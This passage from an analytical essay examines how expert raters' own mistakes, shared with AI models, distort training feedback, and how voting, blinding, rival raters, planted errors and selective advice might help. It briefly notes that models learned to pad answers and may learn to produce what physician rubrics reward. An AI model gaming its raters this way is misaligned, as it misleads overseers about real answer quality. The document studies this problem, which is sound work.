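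These models learned to pad their answers, which is different from learning a specialist's false belief. Padding is also easier to fix, because an expert can spot it. She is much less likely to object to an answer that repeats her own mistake.

### Adding raters with the same training

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to take a majority vote of several. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right 97% of the time, which is better than the model. But if the three trained in the same way, they might all make the same 80 mistakes per 1,000 questions, plus another 20 each at random. Each would still be right 90% of the time, but the vote would be wrong on about 81 questions, making it right 92% of the time, and a vote of a hundred such experts would do no better.

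These experts would also look more reliable, because any two of them would agree on 96% of the questions, compared with 82% for two experts with independent errors. A company that selected raters for high agreement could choose the panel whose votes were less accurate.

Mercor's practice of writing rubrics after consulting other experts has the same limitation. Consultation should remove careless mistakes and eccentric opinions, but it won't remove a belief that everyone in the specialty holds.

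### Where models stand against specialists

The more accurate the model, the more often an expert who rejects answers that contradict her is wrong to do so. By the formula for disagreements given earlier, if the model is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, 68% of the answers she rejects are correct. If the model is right 99% of the time, 92% of them are correct (99 of 108 rejections per 1,000 answers).

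Models have outscored experts on some hard question sets. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews several examples, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When GPQA was built in late 2023, experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%, and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, the leading models had overtaken the experts. In another example, a system built from several models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. That gap exaggerates the system's advantage, because the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, and the company selling the system ran the test.

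Results on medical examinations are less uniform. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared current models with published results for human experts on three sets of questions. The strongest model did better than the experts on MedQA-USMLE and PubMedQA, but not on MedMCQA.

Open-ended clinical questions are harder to score. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as 525 cases with physician-written rubrics and a correction for answer length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on this benchmark in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) and above Grok 4.2 (36.1).

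These scores are shares of rubric points, so they can't be used as accuracies in the formula. OpenAI also built the benchmark and tested its own product on it. A model trained on physicians' rubrics may also be better than a practising doctor at producing what such rubrics reward. In OpenAI's later comparison, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses above those written by other physicians, but if the model and the panel shared a mistake, the panel would have counted it in the model's favour.

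Specialists still outperform models on some other tasks. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on decisions that European executives face, and experts did much better than the models on the 33 questions with expert-written answers. Even the best models solved only just over half of the easiest questions. Whether an expert should defer to a model therefore depends on the task, and a company that hires raters for many subjects will have some who are more accurate than its model and others who are less accurate.

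### What only experts can detect

These findings don't justify replacing specialists with cheaper raters. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites GPQA results in which highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, even though they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and had unrestricted web access. Guessing would have given 25%, since each question has four options. Experts were also often wrong, scoring 65%, but a non-expert's disagreement with a model on these questions gives the developer almost no information.

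In the yes-or-no example, too, an expert's rejection is better evidence that an answer is wrong than a non-expert's, even when the expert shares most of the model's mistakes. A non-expert who is right 60% of the time, with errors independent of the model's, would reject 410 of the 1,000 answers, and only 30 of those would be wrong. A rejection by this non-expert therefore raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 5% to 7%. A rejection by the expert raises it to 32% with independent errors and to 14% with shared ones.

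Specialists also know which questions to ask. About a third of HealthBench Professional's examples come from doctors who looked for the models' weaknesses. Someone who didn't know the symptoms of a stroke could not write a rubric item that penalizes an answer for omitting them.

### Deciding first and hiding the answer

One remedy is to have the rater record her own answer before she sees the model's. This prevents the model's answer from becoming her starting belief, as it did for the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study. It also lets the developer sort her ratings into the eight outcomes. But answering first does not make people reconsider. Physicians in the ear-infection, melanoma and oesophagus studies answered first and still kept most of the mistakes that the AI shared.

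In a stricter version, the expert answers without seeing the model's answer, and a program compares the two. She can't be swayed by a persuasive wrong answer, so this should reduce false conflict errors. It doesn't prevent mistakes that she and the model make separately, which were common in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations even among physicians who could not see the AI's suggestions. In the example above, hiding the model's answers wouldn't change any number in the table, because the expert already judges each answer only by comparing it with her own.

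Hiding the answer is also impractical when it is long, since nobody can grade an essay without reading it. A developer can instead hide who wrote it, as Patwardhan and colleagues did. They warn that style may have revealed which model wrote some answers, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They did not test whether hiding the source changed the ratings. The effect probably varies, since the source mattered to the Greek teachers but made no detectable difference to how much the chest X-ray readers relied on advice. Hiding the source also doesn't stop a wrong answer from matching what the rater already believes.

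### Raters from rival schools

A second expert helps if her mistakes differ from the first one's. In the shared-error case, the first expert accepted 930 answers, 40 of them wrong. Suppose a second expert is also right 90% of the time, but comes from a different school of thought and makes mistakes independently of both the first expert and the model. She would dispute 36 of the 40 wrong answers and 89 of the 890 correct ones. Checking those 125 disputed answers against the evidence would find 36 mistakes, compared with about 5 in a random sample of 125 accepted answers.

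The second expert would also accept 54 of the 60 correct answers that the first expert rejected. Both experts would reject only 15 answers, and 9 of those would be wrong. A joint rejection would therefore be much stronger evidence of a mistake than the first expert's rejection alone.

Mahoney's study of journal reviewers offers indirect evidence. Reviewers who disliked a manuscript's result noticed its error more often, but they also gave the same methods lower marks than other reviewers did. Raters with rival views would probably find more real flaws in answers they disagree with and also reject more good ones, so a developer should check an answer they object to before rejecting it.

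Choosing the rivals is difficult. The two groups in *ClinConsensus* differed mainly in seniority, with mostly residents in the first and mostly attending physicians in the second. A senior doctor and the residents she trained are likely to share many beliefs. A rater can also be independent only because they are misinformed, as the COVID-19 sceptics in the debate study were on some points. The arithmetic above works only if the second expert is as accurate as the first, which a developer can check on questions with verified answers.

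### Asking for reasons, including for acceptance

Raters who have to explain only their rejections have an incentive to accept, because accepting is less work. Requiring a reason for every acceptance removes that incentive and makes raters examine answers they would otherwise approve at a glance. The reason has to be something another person can check, such as a passage in a guideline or a line of a calculation. "This matches my clinical experience" doesn't qualify, because it only restates the belief that made the answer appealing.

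Patwardhan and colleagues asked their graders for detailed justifications, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between experts was still only 71%. No group graded without giving justifications, so the effect of requiring them is unknown, and graders would still disagree about matters of taste however carefully they explained their choices.

The remedy may also fail, because an expert who has to defend an acceptance may quickly find a supporting passage, ignore the one that contradicts it and feel surer than before. In Taber and Lodge's study, the most knowledgeable students argued hardest against what they disliked. It might be better to ask the expert to name the strongest evidence against the answer and say where she looked for it.

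Rater time also limits this. If a checkable reason takes ten minutes, reasons for the 70 rejections in the shared-error case would take about 12 hours, and reasons for the 930 acceptances would take 155. A developer could ask for reasons on a random tenth of the acceptances, but these would include only about 4 of the 40 wrong answers. That is enough to reveal a problem, but about 36 wrong answers would remain in the training set.

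### Planting errors

A developer can measure the problem by planting errors that match the rater's own beliefs. The rater first answers questions whose correct answers have been verified. Some weeks later, the developer shows her the questions she got wrong, with her own wrong answers presented as the model's. The developer mixes these with other answers so that she doesn't notice the pattern. The share of her own wrong answers that she accepts is her false confirmation rate.

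Measuring one person this way takes many questions. An expert who is right 90% of the time makes only 20 mistakes on 200 questions. If she accepts 18 of them when they come back as AI advice, her true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Distinguishing a rater who accepts 90% of such errors from one who accepts 70% takes roughly 60 errors per rater, or about 600 initial questions each.

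Planting mistakes that are common in the specialty, such as advice from a guideline that has since changed, would take less work. The developer would need to confirm that each rater held the mistaken belief. Otherwise, the test would mix errors that match raters' beliefs with errors that contradict them.

Planting errors also works only for mistakes that somebody has already discovered. If everyone in a field believes something false, nobody can plant it as an error. Planted errors can show how a rater treats mistakes that fit the rater's beliefs, but not how many of those mistakes remain in the data.

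### Withholding some of the advice

Another approach is to try to make experts more receptive to answers that contradict them. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For roughly half of the participants, the AI always gave advice. For the rest, it withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions, and the instructions said that it gave recommendations only when it judged them beneficial.

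The last two decisions measured the effect. The AI advised everyone, and always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

| Share who switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made self-rated experts more willing to switch. It seemed to make the others slightly less willing, though this could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant (p = 0.016 with controls). Self-rated experts whose first answers were wrong accepted advice at similar rates in both conditions before the AI first withheld any. Afterwards, they accepted it 67% of the time from the selective AI and 41% of the time from the one that always advised. Wolczynski and colleagues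 conclude that constant advice wears experts out and that withholding some of it prevents this.

The evidence for their explanation is weaker than for the effect. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort with the selective AI, but in the researchers' analysis, lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The experts may also have tired of being contradicted. Where the selective AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended an alternative to whatever the participant had chosen, even if that choice was good. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how often the AI had disagreed with these experts and how often they later accepted its advice, but with only 115 self-rated experts across both conditions, they could have missed one.

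"Expert" here means someone in the top 30% on three questions about their own financial skill. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the selective AI, so the results concern perceived expertise. Credentialed specialists may behave similarly if they are equally confident, but the experiment did not include a group of professionals.

All the advice in the final decisions was correct and contradicted the participant's first choice. The experiment therefore shows how to reduce true conflict errors, but not whether the same people would also have accepted more wrong advice. If the expert in the shared-error example became 15 percentage points more willing to accept answers that contradict her, right or wrong, she would accept about 9 more of the 60 correct answers she had rejected and 1 or 2 more of the 10 wrong ones. She would still approve all 40 mistakes she shares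 with the model.
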